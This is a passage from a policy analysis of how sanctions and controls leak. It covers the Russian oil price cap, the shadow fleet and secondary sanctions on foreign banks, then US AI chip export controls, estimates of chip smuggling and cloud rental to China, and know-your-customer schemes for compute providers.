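Estimates of how much Russian oil still uses Western services vary widely, mostly because they count different things. *G7 crude tankers withdraw from Russia with Urals rising above price cap* (Lin, 2026) counts a tanker if a company in a G7 or allied country owns or operates it, if it flies such a country's flag, or if a Western insurance club insures it. *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026) counts a tanker by its ownership or insurance, and includes refined products such as diesel as well as crude.

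| Date | Western share | What the figure counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | Over 80% | Seaborne oil that used any Western service | FREE Policy Briefs |
| April 2024 | 16% | All cargoes with International Group insurance | Insurance Journal |
| Early January 2025 | 15% | Crude tankers with Western insurance | FREE Policy Briefs |
| May 2025 | 18% | Crude exports outside the shadow fleet | FREE Policy Briefs |
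| May 2025 | 42% | All seaborne oil on Western-insured tankers | FREE Policy Briefs |
| October 2025 | About 35% | Shipments outside the shadow fleet | FREE Policy Briefs |
| February 2026 | 29.2% | Crude exports on tankers with any G7 link | Lin |
| March 2026 | 20.3% | Crude exports on tankers with any G7 link | Lin |
| October 2026 | 37% | All seaborne oil on tankers with a G7 or allied owner or insurer | Wickenden |

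The two figures for May 2025 show how much the choice matters. Western firms have kept a larger role in refined products than in crude. Shipping data in FleetLeaks' *Russia Shifts Oil Exports to Sanctioned Tankers in September* (2026) also support this. In September 2026, tankers under Western sanctions carried 63% of Russia's crude but 55% of all its oil. Crude made up 110.4 million of the 142.7 million barrels, so those tankers must have carried only about 28% of the products.

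Counts differ even for the same month and product. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026) puts the share of September's crude carried on sanctioned tankers at 67%, while another report puts it at 63%.

The largest disagreement is about the level of Western involvement before the war. *Why the G7 Oil Price Cap Failed*, a preprint that uses 25,399 cargo records from 2020 to early 2026, puts the shadow fleet's average pre-war share at 40.5%. That conflicts with the figure of more than 80% of exports using Western services, unless many of the ships it classes as shadow tankers had Western insurance at the time. Western involvement fell on any measure, but the size of the fall depends heavily on which pre-war figure is used.

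The share also moves with the price of oil. When Urals is cheaper than the cap, Western tankers can lawfully carry it, so Russia needs its own fleet less. Urals averaged about $39 a barrel in February 2026, below the $44.10 cap that the EU, Britain and Canada then applied. War between the United States and Iran pushed the average to $71 in March, and the G7-linked share of crude exports fell from 29.2% to 20.3%. A rise in the Western share can therefore result from effective sanctions or simply from cheap oil.

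The 20.3% is suspicious because almost no Urals should have been on sale at a lawful price in March. Some of those cargoes may have been sold under contracts signed before the price rose, and the American cap was still $60. Others probably had false attestations. FREE Policy Briefs raised the same suspicion about a large part of the apparently compliant 35% in October 2025.

### Whether the cap reduced Russia's revenue

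Russian oil became much cheaper than comparable oil after the invasion. Economists disagree about how much the cap had to do with it.

Several studies cited by FREE Policy Briefs, among them Babina and colleagues (2023) and Spiro and colleagues (2025), found that the price cap worked at first. Together with the EU's import ban, it led to large discounts on Russian oil while export volumes held steady, as intended. The effect then wore off as the shadow fleet grew and false paperwork spread. The same economists consider the import ban the more important measure, because it forced Russia to find new, distant buyers and offer them a lower price.

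*Why the G7 Oil Price Cap Failed* concludes that the cap never constrained Russia. It tracks the gap between the prices of Urals crude and Brent, the usual international benchmark. The outbreak of war had by far the largest effect, widening the gap by a cumulative $22.35 a barrel, and the market did not react significantly to any later sanctions announcement. The gap then narrowed gradually, and a simple model in which the war's effect halves every 2.4 years accounts for all of the narrowing.

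The lack of a market reaction is weaker evidence than it seems, because governments discussed the cap for months and traders could have adjusted long before the announcement. If the cap worked in 2023 and then became less effective as the fleet grew, the price gap would also have shrunk gradually, so the price data can't easily distinguish this explanation from the decay model. The preprint relies on statistical associations, without a natural experiment.

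The paper also puts Russia's losses since the invasion at $87 billion to $130 billion, and estimates that the growth of the shadow fleet recovered only $2.2 billion. This is harder to dismiss, because if the cap had caused a large part of the losses, Russia should have recovered more by escaping it. But then it is odd that Russia reportedly spent $14 billion on the fleet. Either the $2.2 billion estimate is too low, or Russia wanted protection against harsher measures, such as the ban on services that the EU had first planned.

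The price cap probably added something to the discount on Russian oil in its first year and very little from 2024 on, though nobody has cleanly separated its early effect from that of the import ban.

### Lowering the cap

The EU and Britain responded by lowering the price cap, with the EU's falling to $47.60 a barrel and then to about $44. Wickenden estimates that a $30 cap, with lower limits for refined products, would have cut Russia's seaborne oil revenue by 25%, or €3.4 billion, in October 2026. That estimate assumes full enforcement, which no cap has ever had.

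Cardoso, Salant and Daubanes use an economic model in another FREE Policy Brief to argue that a lower cap could even help Russia. Russia would earn less on each barrel it sells under the cap, so it would sell fewer of them. With less oil on the market, the world price would rise, and so would Russia's profit on every barrel in the shadow fleet. Suppose the fleet carries three barrels for each one sold under the cap. If the cap falls by $10, Russia loses $10 on the capped barrel, and a $3.34 rise in the world price would make up for it on the other three. (This leaves out the profit on the barrels Russia no longer sells.) In their model, Russia would stop using Western services altogether if the cap were below $34.

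This depends on whether Russia is willing to hold back oil and on how much other producers add. The economists who propose a transport ban doubt that Russia would hold back, because doing so would hurt Russia and its main customers, China and India. Like them, Cardoso and colleagues recommend targeting the ships instead.

### Listing the ships

In January 2025 the United States put many individual tankers on its sanctions list. A shipowner who violates the price cap loses access to Western services, which shadow tankers already do without. Listing a tanker also puts the buyers, ports and banks that deal with it at risk of sanctions, so it can make the ship useless even to customers who have never needed a London insurer.

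The listings reduced the shadow fleet's share of seaborne exports. *Why the G7 Oil Price Cap Failed* reports that this share fell from a peak of 62.6% in 2024 to an average of 51.7% after the listings. Cheaper oil probably caused part of the fall, because by May 2025 every grade of Russian crude was selling within the cap and Western tankers could lawfully return.

The effect also faded. Between March and May 2025, 135 listed tankers still loaded at Russian ports. By October 2025 about 65% of shipments were again using the shadow fleet, much of which consisted of listed ships. A year later, Wickenden found, sanctioned shadow tankers were carrying 60% of Russia's seaborne oil. Buyers evidently found the risk of dealing with a listed ship acceptable. In March 2026 the United States removed much of the remaining risk with a 30-day waiver that let anyone buy Russian oil already at sea, whether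 or not the ship was listed.

European governments also put pressure on the ships through the countries that register them. A merchant ship has to register with a country and fly its flag, and that country should check the ship's condition and insurance. After diplomatic approaches, Panama and other countries struck hundreds of listed tankers from their registers. Many tankers then claimed a flag without permission, which made them legally stateless. Belgium, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany and Sweden have each boarded and detained at least one of these tankers.

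Other tankers move from one lenient register to another. According to KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026), 41 tankers have carried Russian oil under the flag of Equatorial Guinea since December 2025. Twenty of them came from the registers of Cameroon or Sierra Leone, and 12 of the 41 have already moved to another register, mostly Russia's.

The move to the Russian flag is the most important one. In October 2025, 20 Russian-flagged tankers delivered 6% of the shadow fleet's oil, and a year later 62 delivered 47%. RUSI had expected Russia to shelter only part of the fleet, because it would become legally responsible for old ships, but Russia has gone further than that. Boarding a Russian tanker risks a military confrontation, whereas boarding a stateless one is a police matter. Russian warships now escort some tankers through the English Channel.

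### Old ships without Western insurance

KSE Institute found that 93% of the shadow fleet's tankers were more than 15 years old in October 2026. RUSI notes that many are old enough that owners in the ordinary market would scrap them, and that their age makes breakdowns, collisions and spills more likely. About 42% had Russian insurance. Sanctions would make it hard for a Danish or Finnish harbour authority to collect on such a policy after a spill, even if the insurer were willing to pay.

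The coasts most at risk belong to countries that support the price cap. More than a third of the shadow fleet's oil leaves from Russia's Baltic ports and passes through the Danish straits, and 96% of the shadow tankers on that route are over 15 years old. The cap moved part of the oil trade from well-insured ships to badly insured ones, so the risk to these coasts may have risen even while Russia's income fell. Nobody has put a figure on the added risk, so governments can easily leave it out when they judge the policy.

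An EU ban on any tanker that carries Russian oil would be easier to enforce than the price cap. The EU would only have to check whether a ship had called at a Russian port, so false price documents would be useless. Tanker owners would have to choose between Russian oil, about 10% of the world's seaborne oil trade, and trade with the EU, about 23%. Those who chose Russia would charge more, and each extra $5 a barrel in transport costs would cost Russia about 0.5% of its GDP. But owners of tankers near the end of their working lives have little future business to lose, so they would be the first to choose Russia, and the fleet carrying its oil could become even older. The ban's proponents accept this but judge the added danger small.

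RUSI suggests including ship registers in the FATF's country evaluations, so that Cameroon, for example, would have to clean up its register to leave the grey list. The FATF could do this only under its rules on Iran and North Korea, but the tankers and registers that serve those countries often serve Russia too.

### The threat to foreign banks

The price cap restricted what Western companies could do, whereas President Biden's Executive Order 14114, issued in December 2023, was aimed at non-Western banks. It authorised secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign firms outside the sanctioning country's ordinary jurisdiction for dealing with a sanctioned party.

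Cleary Gottlieb's *Impact of Recent U.S. Secondary Sanctions Authority Targeting Foreign Financial Institutions* (2024) explains when the United States can penalise foreign banks for dealings linked to Russia. A bank is at risk if it handles a "significant" transaction for anyone the United States has sanctioned for working in Russia's technology, defence, construction, aerospace or manufacturing sectors. It is also at risk if it helps supply Russia with certain goods its arms industry needs, such as machine tools, bearings, optical systems and materials for making semiconductors. The United States can then close or restrict the bank's dollar correspondent accounts, or freeze its American assets and cut it off completely.

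This was a much stronger threat than the cap for two reasons. A bank can be sanctioned over a payment with no American connection, so a Chinese bank that settles in yuan for a Chinese exporter is still at risk. A bank can also be sanctioned without knowing what it is paying for. A Western insurer that had collected an attestation had largely met its obligations even if the stated price was false, but a bank that had received a false statement from its customer could still lose its dollar accounts. The Treasury advised banks to search their customer lists for links to Russia, send out questionnaires and ask for written assurances, but none of these steps guaranteed safety.

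The United States had used the same dollar leverage in FATCA to make foreign banks report their American clients. This time it wanted banks to refuse business linked to Russia.

### Trade through third countries

The order was a response to leakage. After Western countries stopped selling sensitive goods to Russia, traders in neighbouring countries, who were not bound by the export bans, could still buy the goods and send them on. The economists Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov found in *The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023) that Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose sharply after the sanctions began, with larger increases for sanctioned goods. By March 2023 American officials were warning companies about shipments through Armenia, Belarus, China, Turkey and Uzbekistan. Smugglers have since moved AI chips to China through third countries in a similar way.

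The US government cannot easily find every trading company in Bishkek, and an owner who loses one company can register another the next day. But traders need a bank to receive payment from Russia, and there are far fewer banks than traders, and banks are much easier to punish.

Within two months of the order, news reports described banks in Turkey, China, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia as delaying or refusing payments connected with Russia, even though the United States had not cut off any of them. One large Chinese bank had reportedly stopped all settlements with Russia.

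Exports to Russia also fell, though the fall in China's total lasted only months. According to customs figures, Turkey's exports were about a third lower in the first quarter of 2024 than a year earlier, and they stayed lower for the year. China's were about 16% lower in March, their first fall since 2022, but over the whole of 2024 they were about 4% higher than in 2023.

These figures are a crude measure of the order's effect. They include cars and clothes as well as machine tools, so ordinary trade may have recovered while payments for military goods stayed difficult. They also do not separate the effect of the order from that of other changes in the Russian economy. There is good evidence that banks became more cautious, but weaker evidence of how much equipment Russia's arms factories went without.

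### Why tankers were easier to replace than banks

Russia could get around the shipping bottleneck by buying old tankers, which are sold all the time. A buyer with enough money can collect several hundred one by one. Each ship could operate without the others, so the fleet was useful long before it was complete. Western governments also had little else to take away from owners who had already given up London insurance and European ports.

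It is harder for a bank to do without the West, because most large banks in Shanghai or Istanbul have customers who sell to America or borrow in dollars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank earns $2 million a year from payments to and from Russia and $300 million from business that needs dollar accounts. If handling the Russian payments brings even a 1% yearly chance of losing those accounts, the expected loss is $3 million, which is more than the bank earns from the payments, so it does better to refuse them. Russia could offer higher fees, but it would have to offer them to many banks, and it could not replace their access to the dollar system.

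Small banks with no dollar business, however, have about as little to fear from the order as shadow tankers have from the cap. They could help Russia get around the restrictions on payments, as the tankers did with oil, and so could crypto-assets. The EU evidently thinks this is happening, because its latest proposals target crypto and payment networks in other countries that help Russia evade sanctions.

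The second bottleneck, dollar banking, has also had an easier test. Executive Order 14114 began with payments for arms-related goods, which the United States could obstruct with little harm to itself, whereas blocking payments for oil would raise prices for American drivers. In October 2025 the United States sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, and warned foreign banks that significant dealings with them could bring secondary sanctions, according to AMLP Forum's *OFAC sanctions Russia's 2 largest oil companies*. A year later, KSE Institute found that Rosneft was still the largest seller of oil carried by the shadow fleet, so at least one bank was still taking the payments. The dollar bottleneck has worked best where the United States was most willing to use it, so it is too early to conclude that banking is a stronger bottleneck for every purpose.

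### Sanctions in late 2026

Russia earned about €352 million a day from seaborne crude exports in October 2026, more than in any month since at least January 2022, and China and India each spent record sums on Russian fossil fuels. This was mainly because oil prices were high after the war with Iran, as Russia's total export volumes hardly changed. A price cap that worked would have kept most of that windfall from Russia.

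In July the EU froze its oil price cap at about $44 for the next 12 months, which stopped it from rising with the market, according to AFP's *EU locks in oil price cap in new round of Russia sanctions* (2026). To secure agreement, the other members let a Greek company keep shipping Russian liquefied gas from the Arctic. The full ban on maritime services that the EU had promised is on hold until the G7 agrees to it, which is unlikely under the present American government. Greece and Malta, which have large shipping industries, object that the trade would pass to non-European operators. This is a reasonable objection, since much of the trade already has. But 37% of the oil still travelled with a G7 or allied owner or insurer in October, so a ban could still withdraw services from part of the trade.

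American policy has moved the other way. The Moscow Times' *White House Allows Russian Oil Sanctions Waiver to Expire for Third Time* (2026) reported that the waiver for Russian crude at sea, which the government had twice revived, lapsed again on 17 June. On 9 October the Treasury allowed sales of Russian diesel, including to the United States, until 7 April 2027, but still barred payments from the American accounts of Russia's central bank, finance ministry and national wealth fund (Legal 500, *Weekly Sanctions Update*, 2026). None of that diesel had reached an American port by the end of October.

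Congress tried to commit the president to a harder line. A law that President Trump signed in September would have put tariffs of up to 100% on goods from the five largest importers of Russian crude or gas (Singh and Ward, 2026, *Trump waives key Russia-related sanctions, tariffs before they take effect*). He waived the tariffs and the law's new sanctions on 16 October, two days before they were due to begin. ABC News' *Trump signs order waiving Graham Act sanctions on Russia* (2026) notes that the waiver did not lift any existing sanctions, so the threat to foreign banks remains in place. But the waiver gives the president much more freedom to decide which penalties to keep.

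A bank in Istanbul or Shanghai now has to guess whether the United States would carry out the threat. The EU is also trying to add pressure, though the euro does not have the dollar's reach. In November it sanctioned nearly 50 more Russian banks and financial institutions. *More Russia Sanctions Coming* (Kenyon, 2026) describes the EU's proposed 22nd package, which would cut another 60 Russian banks off from SWIFT, add 70 more ships to its sanctions list and ban tankers with Russian insurance. The member states have not yet adopted it.

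## Export controls on AI chips

Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a large AI model, and only a few companies can design or make the best ones. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of these chips to China, where its AI laws have little reach. The controls have probably left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have. But Chinese companies have smuggled chips, rented them in other countries and bought weaker versions that the rules allowed, and they now make more of their own.

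### Few suppliers

Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips. Before the controls, it had about 90% of the Chinese market, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by the research group Epoch AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. It prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

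In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for exports to China of chips above a performance limit and of machines for making advanced chips.

The United States uses foreign direct product rules to control chips that ordinary export rules would not cover, such as those TSMC makes in Taiwan for Chinese customers. These rules require an American licence for a foreign-made product if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. Holland & Knight (2024), a law firm, explains that such a rule applies only if the product is of a listed kind and is going to a listed country or user, or is meant for a listed use. Advanced chip factories all depend on American tools or software, so these rules can cover nearly every advanced chip. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product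 Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added more of these rules, along with controls on the fast memory that AI chips need.

American companies make many of the machines in a chip factory, but the Dutch company ASML and two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon, dominate lithography, the step that prints the circuits. Japan's Tokyo Electron also competes with American toolmakers. If the United States had acted alone, Chinese factories could have bought many of the machines they needed from these companies, and American firms would have lost sales for little benefit. The Dutch government had never let ASML send its most advanced machines to China. After talks with Washington, Japan restricted exports of a wider range of equipment from July 2023, and the Netherlands followed in September.

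Chinese factories seem to have stocked up in the meantime. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, although some of those sales were of older, unrestricted equipment.

### Chips just below the limit

Under the 2022 limit, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded thresholds for both how fast it calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 chips and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

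The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) closed this gap by dropping the connection test. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly but has fast memory, so it is better at running models than at training them. BIS blocked the H20 in April 2025.

According to Epoch AI, the A800 and H800 made up about 20% of Nvidia's AI chip sales until late 2023, and the H20 made up about 13% from February 2024 until the ban. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, which together had only as much computing power as about 220,000 H100s.

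Buyers who expect a ban have a reason to order early. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the spring of 2025, about a quarter of its total H20 sales up to the ban. But its sales outside China were growing about as fast, so this is weak evidence of stockpiling.

### Smuggling through third countries

Nvidia can sell a company in Kuala Lumpur chips that it cannot sell to one in Shenzhen, and the Malaysian company can then ship them to China. The best-known early estimate of this trade is from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, which extrapolated from known cases. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Those chips would have provided between 1% and 40% of China's capacity for training models, with a median of 10%.

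Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended the estimate to the end of 2025 using two methods. One estimated how many chips had left legal supply chains. Indictments and news reports allege that almost 300,000 H100e were diverted. Epoch AI reduced this figure to account for claims that may be false or overstated, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but allowed for a range of 10% to 80%. A 10% detection rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate.

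Epoch AI's other estimate started from the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers, 38 to 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sold in a year, about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The analyst Aqib Zakaria had earlier used the CNAS figure to project a total for 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
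| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Zakaria | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, chips diverted | To the end of 2025 | 530,000 H100e | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, chips resold | To the end of 2025 | 700,000 H100e | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates agree partly because they share assumptions. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its numbers for sellers in 2024 from CNAS.

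One disputed case also accounts for about 111,000 of the publicly alleged H100e. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them in an audit in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). If so, the alleged total would fall to about 170,000 H100e. Epoch AI's total would fall by less, because its model already allowed for the possibility that none of those chips reached China.

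Grunewald cites a newer report alleging that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. The report relies on two people who know her. Nobody knows how many of the chips came from Megaspeed, which denies smuggling.

Customs records provide evidence about chip smuggling that does not depend on journalists or prosecutors. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the largest American smuggling case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. Countries' trade figures often differ for reasons other than smuggling, but this gap is large, and it covers only one route. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026), which also used Chinese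 government records, identified purchases by universities as another route.

Smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's median estimate, and this is the share that matters for the controls. They provide only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, and Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

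### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use a banned chip without importing it, by renting time on a server in, say, Malaysia. It sends its data over the internet and receives the trained model the same way. Until November 2026 this was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Megaspeed built data centres in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

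The amount of US computing power that China rents through the cloud is harder to estimate than the amount it smuggles, because cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) sold between 2022 and 2025 are available for anyone to rent. China could rent at most that many, and the number it does rent must be far lower.

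Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100 chips from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. If the two estimates are compatible, smuggled and rented chips added a little under 1.2 million more, about half a million of them rented. The rental figure is rough, because Grunewald was writing almost a year later. But it would be only about 6% of the chips available to rent, so Chinese companies could have rented many more.

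### Chinese chips

Nvidia's share of China's AI server market fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, when Chinese companies held 41%, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026).

Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, still produces far less computing power than American companies. Feith, who favours strict controls, cites estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million expected from American companies. He also estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's.

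The two sets of figures are compatible, since Huawei can hold a large share of a market where Nvidia is not allowed to sell its best products. Market shares also count sales, so they don't measure the computing power a buyer loses by replacing an Nvidia chip with a weaker Huawei one. Epoch AI adds that Huawei's chips tend to have many defects and are spread across many developers, which makes it harder to gather enough of them for one large training run.

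### What the law allows now

The United States has relaxed its controls on sales to China and tightened its controls on renting.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the near-automatic refusal of licences to export Nvidia's H200, and chips of similar or lower performance, to China. The H200 is a stronger version of the H100 and far better than the H20, which BIS had blocked nine months earlier. An exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and can send China at most half as many units as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment. The buyer must check who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from eight countries, including China and Russia.

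Grunewald estimated in early November that only about 40,000 H200s had entered China under this policy. That is probably too low, because Nvidia soon afterwards reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in a single quarter, which would be $60,000 a chip if only 40,000 had been sold. Nvidia has stopped shipping these chips to China for now and includes no such sales in its forecasts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

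The rule on renting chips took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of these countries, so a Chinese group cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

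Computing power is "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200 chips at about 15,800 units each. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. The rule adds up the computing power of data centres that are linked to work as one. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

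The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will re-export them. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, and that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are also exempt. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, which gives Malaysia a reason to police a trade it otherwise profits from.

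The remote-access rule may be enforced less strictly than its text requires, because the Commerce Department, which must enforce it, may not have wanted it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, an export-control specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, took this to mean that Commerce had resisted the rule until the White House forced the department to publish it, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

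### Whether the controls held China back

Epoch AI's median estimate implies that at the end of 2025 China had AI chips equivalent to about 1.9 million Nvidia H100s, including smuggled chips. That was 8% to 9% of the world's total of about 22 million. The effect of the controls depends on how much computing power China would have had without them.

China accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's data-centre sales when the H800 was on sale. If it had kept that share, it would have held computing power equal to about 4.2 million H100 chips. Legal imports and its own factories provided 1.2 million, leaving a shortfall of 3 million. Smuggling replaced 660,000 of that, a leakage rate of about 22%, and renting replaced perhaps another 15%. On these assumptions, the controls cut China's computing power by about half, even after counting smuggling and renting.

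That baseline may be too high, because American companies have since spent heavily on data centres and would have bought a growing share of the world's chips anyway. If China's share had fallen to 10% without the controls, or 2.2 million H100e, the shortfall is only 1 million, and smuggling alone replaced two-thirds of it. But 10% is probably too low, because China provided about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, when Chinese companies could legally buy only the weakened H20. The controls have very likely reduced China's computing power, perhaps by a third or more, though nobody has measured the effect directly.

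The effect on Chinese models seems smaller. The best of them trail the leading American models by months, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro briefly outscored several American models. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents indicating that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers belong to a drone distributor, whose supplier was part of an online alcohol business. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, the company's success is partly evidence of leakage, and weaker evidence of how well Chinese developers could do with the chips the rules allow.

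Opponents argue that the controls hurt the United States by pushing China to build its own chip industry. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that American companies would hold back Chinese rivals by competing with them abroad. Chinese experts quoted in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, expect American pressure to speed up China's move to domestic chips.

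The fall in Nvidia's market share fits this argument. So does Beijing's decision to restrict imports of the H20 after Washington allowed sales again in July 2025, which suggests that China no longer wanted to depend on Nvidia even when it could buy its chips. But China was already trying to make its own advanced chips before 2022, and the United States had restricted Huawei since 2019, so some of this shift would have happened without the chip controls.

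Both sides can be right because they mostly describe different periods. Chinese companies now have a large protected market and a strong reason to serve it, which may make them formidable competitors in the 2030s. For now, the controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many chips they can make. Lifting the chip controls would take away some of Huawei's customers but would also immediately give Chinese developers far more computing power. A government that mainly wants to gain time should give more weight to that increase in computing power.

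### Identity checks by cloud companies

Export controls on chips apply when the chips are shipped, but a cloud company deals with its customers continuously and can cut them off at any moment. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed using this relationship in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Cloud companies would identify their largest customers, as banks do, keep records, and report risky customers to the government.

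The scheme would apply only above a threshold, so most customers would never notice it. Suppose a developer wants to use 10²⁶ operations, the level at which SB 53 applies, within 90 days. If each H100 manages 400 trillion operations a second in practice, the developer needs about 32,000 of them. Very few customers rent that many, and a cloud company would almost certainly notice one that did. The company would then find out who owns the customer and tell the government, which could order the company to end the service.

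Requiring cloud companies to check their customers and report large training runs could reach developers that no AI law covers. A company in a country without AI rules still needs chips, and if it rents them from Amazon or Microsoft, its provider is subject to American law. The government would also learn about large training runs before the models existed. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) develops this idea and gives cloud companies four tasks: keeping models and data secure, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing the rules. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States also needs such checks to enforce its existing export controls.

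Parts of the proposal came close to becoming law. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers, mainly to catch hackers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a requirement that the companies report foreigners who train large models. In January 2024, the department proposed a rule covering both, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office a year later, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back.

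Customer checks have instead entered the law through export controls. Chinese buyers of H200s must screen their remote users, and under the November rule data centres must carry out "robust due diligence" on who owns their customers, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). These duties are narrower than those Egan and Heim proposed, because they are aimed at customers tied to particular countries. A data centre does not have to report a large training run by a developer in Brazil or Germany, even if the model might be dangerous.

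Checks would also fail against developers that don't rent chips from a company the United States can punish. If Moonshot rents smuggled servers from a Chinese drone distributor, American officials can't make the distributor check its customers, and a developer that owns its chips has no supplier of rented computing to check it. Both arrangements will become easier as Huawei makes more chips. Stricter checks may also push foreign customers towards cloud companies in other countries, though those companies will still need Nvidia's chips for some years.

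Other developers might deceive the cloud company by renting through a front company. FinCEN's property orders had a similar weakness, because title insurers had to report a buyer's owner but did not have to check the name. When reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees, although the company had bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. A developer could also split its work between several providers to keep each share below the threshold. Only a government that collects reports from all of them could spot this. But training one model across distant data centres is slow and difficult, so the threshold would still hinder the developer.

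Identity checks can help a government find the few developers who train very large models, but not the many people who later use them. The checks are least useful once a developer has released a model's weights, because people can run small models without a cloud company.

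## Why some of these rules worked and others leaked

None of these rules covered everyone, but some still achieved much of their aim. Others leaked, and Russia largely escaped the oil price cap within about two years. Tax information exchange and the sanctions on Russia each have two rows in the table because governments tried two methods for each, with different results.

| Rule | Who was left out | Main aim | Bottleneck or backstop | What leaked | Result |
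|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax treaties of 2009 | Havens with no treaty with the saver's country | Tax revenue | None | Deposits, perhaps 80% of the fall | Little extra tax |
| Common Reporting Standard | The United States; property | Tax revenue | None, but all the main havens joined | Some money, to property and perhaps the United States | Danish offshore tax gap down about 70% |
| Global minimum tax | Non-adopting countries; smaller groups; American groups since 2026 | Tax revenue | Other countries collect the missing tax | Over half of profit shifting may continue | At least €79 billion in 2024 |
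| Reports on cash home purchases | Other counties; trusts | Information | Title insurers | Very little | No clear fall in purchases, a few leads |
| Money-laundering standards | Self-held crypto wallets; lax countries | Less laundering | Correspondent banks and crypto exchanges | Unmeasured | Better laws, little criminal money seized |
| Oil price cap | Shippers and insurers outside the West | Lower Russian income | Western shipping and insurance | Most crude exports | Some early effect, then very little |
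| Threat to foreign banks | Banks with no dollar business | Fewer arms-related goods | Dollar accounts | Unmeasured | More cautious banks, unclear effect on arms |
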